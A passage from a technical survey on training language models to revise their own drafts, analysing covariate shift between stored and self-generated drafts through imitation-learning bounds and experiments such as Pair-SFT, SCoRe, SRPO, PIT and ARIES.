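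The loss in this table is covariate shift without compounding. The reviser has not yet acted, so it can't have made the draft harder to revise. If performance drops sharply on the first round, the likely cause is the stored drafts' coverage or the difficulty of the model's own mistakes, not accumulated error.

Reweighting the existing data may correct some of this shift without new labels. Spencer and colleagues give more weight to stored examples in states that the learner reaches more often than the expert did. If C is finite, the bound becomes uT(ε + γ), where ε is the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. Their method needs a simulator to find which states the learner reaches. For revision, running the reviser is a perfect simulator, because its output is the next draft. However, ratios for long texts are hard to estimate, and weighting can't make up for kinds of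 drafts that are missing from the dataset.

### Later rounds and recovery

From the second round on, the reviser's mistakes affect its inputs. Spencer and colleagues prove that the performance gap between behaviour cloning and the expert is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. For a reviser trained on stored drafts, only a version of TCuε holds, where C compares the drafts it receives over all T rounds with the stored ones. This bound follows from applying the one-round bound to every round, and equals 0.4 when C = 4, u = 1, T = 5 and ε = 0.02. But C may be much larger in later rounds, when the drafts are themselves revisions.

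All these totals include the loss from every round, but a user often sees only the last answer. If only that answer matters, the cloning argument gives a bound of Tε, or 0.1 in the running example, because an early disagreement adds to the loss once rather than at every later step. The handover argument can give an even smaller bound. If the ideal reviser writes an equally good answer whatever draft it receives, an early mistake does no harm once that reviser takes over. The extra loss is then at most the learner's error rate in the last round, measured on the drafts it receives in that round.

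Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small if the expert can recover within a few steps of a mistake. Spencer and colleagues define a strict form of this property, *one-step recoverability*, in which some policy can bring the next states close to the expert's from any distribution of states. A reviser can usually recover in one step by discarding a bad draft and answering the question afresh, whereas a kart that has left the track may not be able to.

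A learner that sometimes discards its draft limits how much its mistakes compound. Suppose that in each round, whatever the draft contains, it discards the draft with probability at least r and answers from the question alone. Discarding the draft ends the effect of earlier mistakes, so a bad revision affects at most 1/r rounds on average, including the one in which it occurs. Under the other assumptions of behaviour cloning, the extra loss is at most Tε/r. With r = ½ and the usual numbers, that bound is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a learner that never starts afresh.

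A reviser that always starts afresh avoids compounding its errors but doesn't improve accuracy. If 60% of first attempts are right, it stays at 60%. To improve accuracy, a reviser has to discard wrong drafts more often than right ones. Suppose it discards half of the wrong drafts and a tenth of the right ones, and each fresh attempt is right 60% of the time. It then fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 4% of right ones, so one round raises accuracy by 9.6 points. If those rates held, accuracy would level off after several rounds. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since wrong drafts cluster on hard questions.

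A reviser may also fail to start afresh even when it could. This failure shows in ε, which reflects the learner's own behaviour, because u describes only what the expert could do after a mistake. A reviser that has seen only drafts with small flaws may keep polishing a hopeless one. Recovery is even harder if the prompt retains every earlier draft, or if actions have lasting effects, as they do for the software agents trained with DAgger in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026).

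### When length does not matter

The T²ε bound keeps the error per step fixed while T grows. In 2024, Foster and colleagues instead studied how well behaviour cloning performs after training on n complete expert runs. They found that, under certain conditions, its performance guarantee does not get worse as the runs get longer.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. Let K be the number of policies that training can choose from, and let D be the Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's. The square of D is the sum, over all possible runs, of (√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the probabilities of a run under the learner and the expert. With probability at least 1 − δ,

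D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ)/n.

If each whole run receives a score between 0 and 1, the learner's expected score is at most D below the expert's. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, D is at most 0.058, whether a run has 5 steps or 500.

This is consistent with the older bound. A longer run contains more examples, so training on a fixed number of complete runs can lower the error per step as T grows. Scoring the whole run between 0 and 1 also removes the factor of T that comes from adding up the losses at each step.

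The conditions are demanding. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly. Training must maximise the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does. The set of candidates must not grow too quickly with T, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. The data must be complete expert runs, with starting states drawn from the same distribution the model will face in use.

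A developer could meet the last condition by recording an expert revising the model's own first drafts over several rounds. Stored preference pairs do not meet it. So the result shows that cloning errors need not compound, but it does not protect against the shift in the first round.

Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens when no candidate policy matches the expert. They construct cases in which the best available policy is at squared distance ε² from the expert (ε now measures this unavoidable gap), but training on log-likelihood finds one at squared distance of order ε²T, capped at a constant. Ignoring constants, if the best squared distance is 0.001, the trained policy's could be around 0.005 for 5 steps and 0.5 for 500.

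A different estimator avoids this growth in principle, but it requires a min–max optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any objective that sums a separate loss for each step has a worst-case factor that grows at least in proportion to T. Online methods use such objectives, so expert labels on the learner's own states do not prevent this worst-case growth.

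This kind of mismatch is likely in revision. An expert who corrects drafts with the answer key has information that the reviser won't have when it is deployed. A small model may also be unable to reproduce a larger model's corrections. In both cases, the reviser can learn to write corrections in the expert's style without learning to tell which drafts need them.

### Training on fixed dialogue histories

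Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive similar bounds for language models in conversation in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. Developers often train these models to write the next reply in a stored dialogue whose earlier replies came from another system. In use, the model's own replies make up half the history.

The bound compares the learned policy with the one that produced the stored dialogues. Let ε_t be the average distance between their replies at turn t, given a stored history, and let Δ_t be the distance between the histories that they produce by that turn. Both distances are sums of absolute differences in probability, so they are twice the total variation distance. If rewards per turn lie between −R and R, the two policies' total rewards differ by at most

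R × Σ (Δ_t + ε_t), for t = 0 to T − 1.

Each turn widens the gap between histories by at most ε_t. Since both policies start from the same user requests, Δ_0 is zero, and the total is at most R × Σ (T − t)ε_t. With five turns, a 2% chance of a different reply at each turn (ε_t = 0.04) and R = 1, the bound is 0.04 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is half that, 0.3, the same as the cloning bound with evenly spread errors.

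In revision, Δ_0 is not zero, because the first draft comes from a different source than the training drafts. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this mismatch adds at most T times the initial total variation distance to the bound. In the example with 5% division slips, that distance is 0.25, so the mismatch adds 1.25, about four times as much as the compounding errors. Over a few rounds, the choice of starting drafts may therefore matter more than the feedback between rounds.

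Wang and colleagues say the shift severely degrades dialogue quality, but their theorem only limits the gap between the two policies' rewards, and either policy could have the higher one. Training is supposed to make the model reply differently from the logs, so a policy whose replies are much better than the logged ones will have a large ε_t, and therefore a large bound, even if it handles its own histories well.

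A second theorem has the same form and covers the error from training with a simulated user who behaves differently from real people. Plain self-revision doesn't have this error, because nobody replies between rounds. The error does occur if a simulated user or a learned judge comments on each draft during training.

Their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model suggest that both sources of error matter. On maths conversations, the model reached 85.0% accuracy after training on fixed histories and 89.3% after training on its own conversations with a simulated user that was only prompted. Accuracy reached 91.5% when the simulated user had also been trained on dialogues from a larger model. These figures, averaged over three runs, measure accuracy at the end of a conversation, so they don't test whether the loss grows with the square of the number of turns.

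On document editing, which is closer to revision, training with a simulated user helped or hurt depending on whether that user was a prompted model or a trained one. The untrained model scored 32.2 for overlap with the target text, and training on fixed histories raised the score to 33.8. The score was 26.1 with the prompted user and 34.6 with the trained one. The 0.8-point difference between the trained user and fixed histories is within the variation between runs.

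## Experiments comparing fixed drafts with the model's own

A reviser can in theory fail on its own drafts, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. A direct test would change only the drafts, and Kumar and colleagues came close to this with maths problems. Other experiments change several things at once, but they help to show which kinds of unfamiliar draft cause trouble. The revisers that learned from stored drafts in these experiments were trained by supervised fine-tuning, with one target answer per draft, so the results are only indirect evidence about revisers trained on preferences.

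### Maths drafts from before and during training

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, solve competition problems from the MATH dataset and then revise its solutions. They turned the results into training data in two ways. STaR trains the model to reproduce the revisions that corrected a wrong draft. Pair-SFT pairs wrong answers with right answers to the same question, so the target need not be a revision of the draft. Its examples closely resemble stored preference pairs, but they always go from the wrong answer to the right one. Each dataset also has an extended version in which some drafts are already right.

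The table shows how each model did when it revised its own drafts once, on 500 test problems. The last two columns give fix and break rates calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Revision gain | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 12% | 35% |
| STaR, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 6% | 4% |
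| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

Almost all of Pair-SFT's 13-point advantage over the base model comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The base model fixed 23 answers and broke 79, while the Pair-SFT model fixed 27 and broke 18. Its net gain of 9 from 45 changes could easily be due to chance.

The base model is also easy to beat. Its revision prompt included the sentence "There might be an error in the solution above", which may have encouraged it to change right answers. With Self-Refine, a prompting method in which the model first writes feedback on its draft, the same untrained model lost only 1.0 point. More recent prompts are written to avoid suggesting an error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, uses a critic prompt with instructions to assume neither that the answer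 is right nor that it is wrong, and to flag only errors the model can identify.

Unfamiliar drafts are only one possible reason for Pair-SFT's small gain. Another is that the model rarely edits, which would limit how many errors it fixes wherever its drafts come from. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text each model changed and found that both STaR and Pair-SFT often left the draft untouched. The extended Pair-SFT model is an extreme case of this behaviour collapse, since its revisions never changed whether an answer was correct.

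To separate the two causes, they tested the Pair-SFT model throughout training, both on fixed drafts that it had written before training and on its current drafts. The correction rate on the fixed drafts rose for training problems and, slightly, for validation problems that the model had not trained on, but the rate on its current drafts fell substantially.

These opposite trends are the strongest evidence in the paper for covariate shift. If the model had become more reluctant to edit, its correction rate would presumably have fallen on both sets. Its remaining mistakes also probably hadn't become much harder to correct, because its first drafts were about as accurate after training (52.4%) as before (52.6%).

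However, the two sets of drafts probably differ in other ways besides which version of the model wrote them. According to Kumar and colleagues, the fixed validation drafts follow the same distribution as the training drafts. If the training drafts came from the basic Pair-SFT dataset, they were all wrong, whereas about half of the model's own drafts are right. Kumar and colleagues also sampled the fixed drafts, but their evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Sampled answers tend to contain more random errors, and a model can fix many of these by answering again.

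The falling curve is also hard to reconcile with the table. The Pair-SFT model fixed slightly more of its own mistakes than the base model, 11% against 10%, but it should have fixed fewer if training had steadily weakened its ability to correct its own drafts. The fall may have started from an early peak, or the curve may track something other than the fix rate. Kumar and colleagues report the curve only as a chart for a single model and training method, so their result is better evidence that performance on the two kinds of draft can differ than of how large the difference usually is.

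### Programs from an older model

In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and tested it on two coding tasks. In MBPP-R, the model has to repair wrong programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. In HumanEval, it writes its own programs and then revises them without seeing the tests that decide whether they pass. The table includes SCoRe, the paper's reinforcement learning method, which trains the model on its own drafts.

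| Model | Stored programs repaired | Own programs right before | After | Revision gain | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 17% | 9% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 | 10% | 11% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 32% | 6% |

Pair-SFT made the model 12.5 points better at repairing stored programs, but revising its own programs, which had helped before the training, now hurt. Pair-SFT was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing stored programs, yet SCoRe's gain from revising its own drafts was 14 points higher.

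Part of the gap between Pair-SFT's 60% on stored drafts and 10% on its own existed before training. The base model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, had no training in revision and repaired 47% of PaLM 2's wrong programs but 17% of its own. It can probably solve many of the exercises that PaLM 2 failed, so it can repair those programs by writing new ones, whereas it has already failed to solve the problems behind its own wrong drafts. The result to explain is therefore the effect of training, which raised the repair rate from 47% to 60% on stored programs and lowered it from 17% to 10% on the model's own.

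The two tasks also use different problems, and only MBPP-R's come from the same collection of exercises as the training data. MBPP's standard prompt includes the tests that a program must pass, which could make a stored program easier to check. Every draft in MBPP-R is wrong, so a model that rewrites everything can't break a correct one. On HumanEval, more than half of the model's drafts are correct, and rewriting them risks breaking them. The comparison therefore changes the author of the drafts, the share that are correct and the problems together.

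A better model also leaves harder errors. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the base model got 76 wrong at first and fixed 13 of them, while the Pair-SFT model got 72 wrong and fixed 7. Suppose both models failed at first on the same problems, except for four that Pair-SFT solved immediately and the base model solved only after revision. The base model would then have fixed only 9 of the 72 problems that both got wrong. Harder errors would explain four of the six lost fixes, and the other two could be chance. They can't explain the much larger gap with SCoRe, which fixed 25 programs and broke 5. But SCoRe also changes the training objective, so we can't credit its success to the source of the drafts alone.

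### Errors that closely match the training data

A reviser might cope with its own mistakes if the stored data contained enough similar ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Their models correct errors partway through an answer instead of revising a finished draft, but the same principle applies because they train on supplied errors and then have to correct their own.

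They trained on two tasks. One was to multiply four-digit numbers step by step. The other was to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly filling a cell that has only one possible number. For each task they trained one model on correct solutions alone and a second on a mixture in which 20% of solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each injected error has three parts:

1. A wrong step replaces the right one. For example, 9872 + 86380 becomes 106252, because of a false carry.
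2. The solution announces the mistake with the words "Ah! I made a mistake".
3. The right step follows, giving 96252.

The model is trained to produce the announcement and the correction but not the wrong step, so it doesn't learn to make the error.

Wu and colleagues based the injected errors on a study of the mistakes models make, then checked how well the two matched for multiplication. For each base model, they took 100 solutions in which the version trained on correct solutions had made an error. They drew 10,000 candidates from the injector at each error and found an exact copy in 95% of cases for Qwen, 99% for Gemma and 96% for Llama.

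In the correction test, the model trained on injected errors continued a solution that had been cut off just after its first error. That error was either injected or natural, meaning that the model trained on correct solutions had made it.

| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
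| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

Training on injected errors also improved final accuracy only a little. It added less than five points on multiplication, and on Sudoku it added about ten points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

The natural errors came from the tested model's sibling rather than from the tested model itself. The two models share a starting point and most of their training examples, so their errors are probably similar, but the tested model may have learned to avoid some of its sibling's mistakes or to make others. The scoring is also strict, because a model gets credit only if it announces the error in the next step and corrects it in the one after. Wu and colleagues print one solution in which the model misses a mistake at first but corrects it near the end.

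The high coverage makes the result surprising, since a model that corrects almost every injected error should also correct identical natural ones. The difference may come from where the errors occur. For Qwen on multiplication, the injector gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in about 70% of cases, and Qwen failed to correct 60% of natural errors. If the 100 sampled solutions are typical, at least 30% of natural errors must have been both above that 15% threshold and left uncorrected. At each of those steps, the injector would produce the same uncorrected error more than 15% of the time. Yet Qwen corrected 99% of injected errors, so such steps can make up at most about 7% of the places where the injector put errors.

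The injected errors matched the form of the natural errors but not their location, because the injector chose steps at random, whereas a model errs at the steps that are hard for it. A model that adds two numbers wrongly may well get the same sum wrong when it tries again. Consistent with this, when Qwen failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the original mistake in 25% of cases. Wu and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing where to inject errors, but these did not improve correction.

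In Sudoku, recognition fell from 94% to 8%, even though checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding the right one. This suggests that hard steps were not the whole problem. Wrong moves may have been less well covered in Sudoku, but the paper gives no coverage figures for it. The injector used an equal mix of illegal moves and moves into cells that still had more than one possible number. An earlier version with only illegal moves had not taught correction at all.

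In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) found that a model's chance of deleting a mistake depended even more sharply on the type of mistake. The models had 100 and 300 million parameters and wrote text through insert, move and delete actions. In training, they sometimes typed a wrong token copied from within four places in the same text, deleted it at once and typed the right one. Diab then planted single mistakes and measured the probability that the model's next action was to delete the mistake. This probability was 85–87% for a repeat of the previous token, 51–53% for a nearby token like those in training, and 14–19% for a random token. It was 5% for a plausible but wrong token written by GPT-2, hardly more than the 4% for a correct token.

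In a smaller experiment, Diab changed the training errors from nearby tokens to random ones. The model's probability of deleting a planted random token rose from 16% to 43%, but its probability of deleting a repeated token fell from 82% to 15%. The model therefore learned to spot the kind of error it had practised on rather than errors in general. It is less clear whether practice on plausible errors would have taught it to spot those. A version trained on GPT-2's substitutes deleted few random or repeated tokens, but Diab doesn't report how it did on plausible ones.

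### Drafts that are already right

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a model to revise answers using only wrong drafts. They sampled 64 answers to each MATH training question from PaLM 2-S* and built training examples in which up to four wrong answers come before a right one. The last wrong answer was the one most similar in wording to the right answer, which was meant to teach the model to edit a draft instead of ignoring it.

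In use, the prompt for each revision includes the model's earlier answers, some of which are correct. The reviser turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. The obvious difference between training and use is that the training data lacked correct drafts, though the drafts in use also came from a different version of the model than the stored ones.

Revision can still raise accuracy with a break rate of 38%. By the identity for revision gain, the fix rate must exceed 9.5% for revision to help if 20% of drafts are right, and 57% if 60% are right. Snell and colleagues found that average accuracy still rose gradually from one revision to the next, which can happen when most drafts are wrong.

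To fix this, they chose among all the answers in a chain of revisions instead of taking the last one. They chose either by majority vote or with a verifier, a separate model trained to judge whether an answer is right. If a reviser answers the remainder question with 3, then 1, then 3 again, a majority vote returns the correct answer, 3, even though the first revision changed it to 1. With either method, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts.

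This protects right answers without making the reviser better at recognising them. Voting also requires several answers that can be compared exactly, so it works for numbers but not for summaries. Covariate shift affected the verifier too, because one trained on the base model's answers worked less well on the reviser's. Snell and colleagues therefore trained another on the reviser's output.

Kumar and colleagues found that training only on wrong drafts doesn't always produce a high break rate. Trained on such data, STaR broke 35% of right answers, but Pair-SFT broke only 7%. Adding right drafts cut STaR's break rate to 4%, but also halved its fix rate, from 12% to 6%. For Pair-SFT, the same addition led to behaviour collapse. A model learns from right drafts when to stop revising, but if it can't tell them from wrong ones, it may learn to leave every draft unchanged.

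Snell and colleagues also tried training on drafts from the reviser itself. They had it write chains of up to five answers, stopped each chain at the first right answer, and retrained the base model on those right answers. With the new reviser, additional revisions substantially lowered accuracy. They suspect that the new data strengthened spurious correlations between drafts and targets. The stopping rule also meant that every draft before the right answer was wrong, so the new data, like the original data, had no examples of correct drafts being revised.

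### Stored corrections as a measure of progress

Developers often decide when to stop training by measuring the model's loss on examples held back from the training data. For a reviser, this loss measures how well the model predicts stored corrections of stored drafts. Snell and colleagues found it a poor guide, because versions of their model from well after the loss had begun to rise were much better at revising than earlier ones. They think this happened because the held-back examples had become unlike the text that the trained model produces.

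A lower loss can also come with lower accuracy. In a pilot with two Qwen3 models, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) gave a teacher the solution to each problem and had it continue from a partial answer that contained an error. The paper then trained student models on varying amounts of the continuations that reached the right result. The more corrections a student trained on, the better it predicted corrections for other questions. But when students had to continue from an error without seeing the solution, those trained on any of the three amounts of corrections were less accurate than those trained with the standard method, which included no corrections. The largest amount also reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks compared with no training, by 7.25 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.42 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

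This pilot held back only 25 and 20 questions, too few to estimate the effect precisely. It also doesn't vary who made the errors, so it doesn't test covariate shift between drafts. One plausible reason for the result is that the teacher knew the solution and the student didn't.

### When training on fixed drafts does transfer

*DRIFT* (2026) cites the diagnosis of covariate shift as a reason to weight stored conversations differently during training, and *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses it to interpret its own results on repairing code. But some newer experiments show that supervised training on fixed drafts can make a model better at revising its own drafts.

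He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Self-Distillation Zero*. They sampled answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had the model revise them, and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 cases in which the revision was right. The model was therefore trained on drafts from before fine-tuning but tested on drafts it wrote afterwards, the same mismatch that Kumar and colleagues studied. On problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, revision raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 1.1 for the original model.

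The crucial difference is that He and colleagues told the model whether each draft was right, both in training and in the test. They followed each wrong draft with a statement that the response was incorrect and that the model would start over, and each right one with only a request to rephrase it. The model never had to decide whether a draft needed changing, so the risk of breaking right answers was much smaller. The result suggests that a model can still repair errors after a change of drafts, but it doesn't show whether the model could find them unaided. The paper also has no matching test on stored drafts, so it can't show how much of the skill carried over. The test covered about 1,000 questions, but most must be repeats because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems.

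*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers further evidence of transfer. Fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections closed 76% of the gap between how well the model corrected external errors and how well it corrected its own. Results were weaker in *Features as Rewards* (2026), where 1,000 to 3,000 steps of supervised training on corrections raised the share of false statements that a model fixed by only about 2–4%, a gain that reinforcement learning achieved comparatively easily.

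Another approach is to take a model trained on artificial errors and train it further on its own errors. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, did this with LLaDA2.1-mini, which fills in many tokens at once and can later overwrite them. The model originally learned to replace random tokens, but the errors it makes in use are plausible guesses. Yao had the model fill in gaps in ordinary English prose, then trained it to correct its wrong guesses and keep the right ones.

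Accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school maths problems, rose from 82.3% to 87.8%. Many of the gains came from problems where the old model had found the right number but miswritten it in the final answer, for example as 4440 instead of 1440. The model also made fewer edits per 100 tokens on all four benchmarks, so it improved partly by leaving more of its text alone. On a harder competition test, it solved 9 of 30 problems both before and after the training. Yao didn't train a comparison model on random errors in the same prose, so the additional training alone may account for some of the gain.

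## Results of preference-trained revisers on their own answers

Revisers trained on preference pairs have a better record than the supervised revisers that Kumar and colleagues tested. In three studies, models that learned at least partly from stored pairs improved newly written answers, mostly on open-ended tasks such as summaries and general questions. Training on fixed drafts can therefore work, but how much of the skill carries over is much less clear, because none of the studies also measured how well the same reviser did on stored drafts.

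### Summaries revised up to five times

Choi and colleagues tested SRPO, the method whose ideal solution does not depend on μ, with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023. They fine-tuned the model on 116,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries from the TL;DR dataset, then trained it on that dataset's stored preference pairs. To test it, they had the model summarise a text, then gave it the text again with its own summary and had it write a new one, for up to five rounds. Half of the test texts were new Reddit posts, and the other half were news articles from XSum, a dataset not used in training. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person.

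On XSum, the SRPO model's summaries beat the human ones 90% of the time after five rounds of revision, 15 percentage points more often than the summaries of a model trained with DPO. On Reddit posts, the SRPO model's fourth revision scored highest, and its lead over the DPO model was smaller. The models trained with DPO and IPO did not improve by revising on either dataset.

The model wrote every draft in this test, and the XSum texts were also unfamiliar to it, so the gain is good evidence that a reviser can generalise beyond the stored drafts it was trained on. A second experiment links the gain to training on those drafts. When Choi and colleagues varied α, the weight on the reviser loss, models with a higher α gained more from repeated revision, and training with the reviser loss alone came close to the best result.

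The comparison with DPO is less informative. The DPO and IPO models never saw a draft in their prompt during training, and the prompt does not ask for a better summary. In all three examples the paper prints, the DPO model returned its draft word for word. The comparison therefore shows that training on revision helps, but not that SRPO teaches it better than other methods would. SRPO's 15-point lead also includes any difference in quality between the two models' first drafts.

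Length may explain part of the win rate, since Choi and colleagues did not correct for it. The human summaries in their two XSum examples are single sentences of 19 and 21 words. In one example, about a petition on grave decorations, the SRPO model's first revision added the minister's reason for rejecting the petition, which lengthened the draft from 20 words to 36. The next four rounds changed nothing. In the other, about the Irish border after Brexit, the revision was slightly shorter than the draft and put the main point first. A judge could reasonably prefer both revisions, but a judge biased toward detail would also tend to prefer a long summary to a one-sentence human summary.

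### A single useful revision on harder prompts

Choi and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 stored pairs of answers written by various chatbots. They tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's instruction-tuned version. The SRPO model did best after one revision, with a win rate of 56%. Further revision lowered the win rates of all the models tested.

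One revision therefore helped, even though other systems had written the stored drafts SRPO trained on. In direct comparisons, SRPO's answers beat DPO's 54% of the time when neither model had revised and 67.5% of the time when both had revised once. DPO's answers may have got worse, so that increase doesn't measure SRPO's own improvement. SRPO's answers may have declined in later rounds because its training didn't include drafts like its own revisions. But models with no training in revision declined too, so the cause may be more general.

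### A reward for the gap between draft and revision

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, used reinforcement learning instead of an offline loss. In their method, PIT, a *policy model* trained on human preferences in the usual way writes the draft. A separate PIT model, which starts from the same version of Google's PaLM 2, revises that draft in the first round and its own text in later rounds.

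An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time. PIT's reward model takes a question, a revision and a draft, and estimates how much better the revision is than the draft. Let w be the preferred answer in a stored pair, l the other answer, and r(a, b) the reward for turning draft b into revision a. Training pushes the rewards towards this order:

r(w, l) ≥ r(w, w) ≈ r(l, l) ≥ r(l, w).

The reward should be highest for turning the worse answer into the better one, intermediate for copying either answer, and lowest for making a good answer worse. For each pair of rewards that should differ, the loss adds −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the reward that should be higher, r₂ is the other reward, and σ is the logistic function. This term is larger when the two rewards are in the wrong order.

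Wang and colleagues included unchanged copies of drafts in the reward model's training data because, without them, the model learned to score the revision without using the draft. They also considered subtracting one ordinary reward score from another, but earlier work had found such scores unreliable for good answers. On one of their datasets, the finished reward model gave copies a negative reward. This should discourage behaviour collapse, since a reviser that returns every draft unchanged would score lower than one that makes modest improvements.

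The training used separate thirds of the preference data for three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches PIT to write w when given the question and l.
2. The reward model learns the ordering above.
3. In reinforcement learning, PIT writes new revisions, and the reward model scores each one against its draft. A KL penalty keeps PIT near the fine-tuned model.

PIT's reinforcement learning has two stages. The first uses both answers from the stored pairs as drafts, and the second uses answers sampled from the policy model. PIT is therefore not purely a fixed-draft method, but Wang and colleagues also trained one version with only the first stage and another with only the second. They tested all three versions on the policy model's answers to 1,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues between people and AI assistants, and judged the results with an independently trained reward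 model.

| Drafts used in reinforcement learning | Revision better | Revision worse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers only | 40.5% | 36.1% | +4.4 |
| Policy model's answers only | 28.9% | 28.7% | +0.2 |
| Stored answers, then the policy model's | 46.3% | 32.3% | +14.0 |

The reviser trained only on stored drafts improved answers slightly more often than it harmed them, but the difference (405 wins to 361 losses) could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues say this training leads to "a disaster" because the reviser never sees the policy model's answers, but the table shows a milder result. Training only on the policy model's answers did no better. According to Wang and colleagues, these answers were too hard to improve at first, so the reviser needed to practise on easier drafts before them. The judge preferred the policy model's answer to the better stored answer in 68% of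 cases, and the stored answer in 18%.

The same difference in quality makes it hard to attribute the small gain in the first row to unfamiliar drafts, because good drafts leave less to improve, whoever wrote them. The reviser trained in both stages also had more training, since its second stage started from the version trained only on stored answers. The results support training a reviser on the kind of draft it will revise in use, but they don't show how much of the extra ten points comes from familiarity.

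The full version of PIT improved answers on all three datasets that Wang and colleagues tried. With GPT-4 as the judge, the revisions' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 28 points on conversations, 20 on Reddit summaries and 34 on made-up requests with several requirements. With the independent reward model as the judge, the margins were smaller, at 14 points on conversations and 7 on summaries. Wang and colleagues did not use the reward model to judge the third dataset.

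People judged only one comparison, between PIT and the prompting method Self-Refine. On 170 conversations, they preferred PIT's revision 47% of the time and Self-Refine's 24%, whereas GPT-4 slightly favored Self-Refine's. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT-4's bias toward long, detailed answers. If they are right, GPT-4 may also have overrated PIT's revisions when comparing them with the original drafts, a comparison no person judged. In one example from the paper, PIT expanded a 61-word answer about mayors' term limits to about 200 words, making the same point about turnover in leadership three times.

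Repeated revision brought no steady gain. Wang and colleagues rated answers in conversations using Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The drafts were rated 921 and the first revisions 1,033, which predicts that the revisions would beat the drafts in about two comparisons out of three. Ratings for the next four rounds stayed between 1,016 and 1,036. Part of the first gain may not be due to revision, since the drafts in this test were sampled with more randomness than the revisions.

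### Stored pairs first, the model's own answers later

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on what training on stored preference pairs can achieve, because *ARIES* reports results both before and after the model trained on its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions and to improve given drafts. Then they trained it on 30,000 stored pairs from UltraFeedback, using four parts SRPO's reviser loss to one part DPO loss.

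After this offline stage, the model answered 5,000 new questions and revised each answer three times. A separate reward model picked the best and worst of the four versions, and Zeng and colleagues trained the model on these pairs. They then repeated the process with 10,000 more questions. The drafts in each batch came from the checkpoint just before training on that batch, so they were much closer to the model's own drafts than the stored ones, though not strictly its own.

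Each cell in the table gives the score of the first answers and then the score after three revisions. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the win rate against a GPT-4 model's answers on 805 general questions, statistically corrected for length. The Arena-Hard score is also a win rate, and the MATH score is accuracy.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored pairs | 17.9 → 18.3 | 16.5 → 12.6 | 35.1 → 34.6 |
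| ARIES, stored pairs | 19.1 → 28.8 | 17.4 → 23.5 | 38.3 → 42.4 |
| ARIES, one batch of its own answers | 32.7 → 50.2 | 31.9 → 37.5 | 46.1 → 47.8 |
| ARIES, two batches | 45.0 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 50.3 | 48.7 → 50.1 |

The second row shows the clearest success for training on fixed drafts. This model had learned to revise only from stored answers, yet revising its own answers raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.7 points. The gain was 8.5 points without the length correction, so longer answers don't explain it.

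The DPO result also depends on the length correction. Without it, revision appears to lower the DPO model's win rate from 16.7% to 12.6%, but with it the score hardly changes. The revision prompt asks for a concise answer, so the DPO model's revisions were probably shorter, and the judge seems to have scored them lower for it. Zeng and colleagues report that their baseline models get worse when they revise, but much of this decline on AlpacaEval 2 may be due to length.

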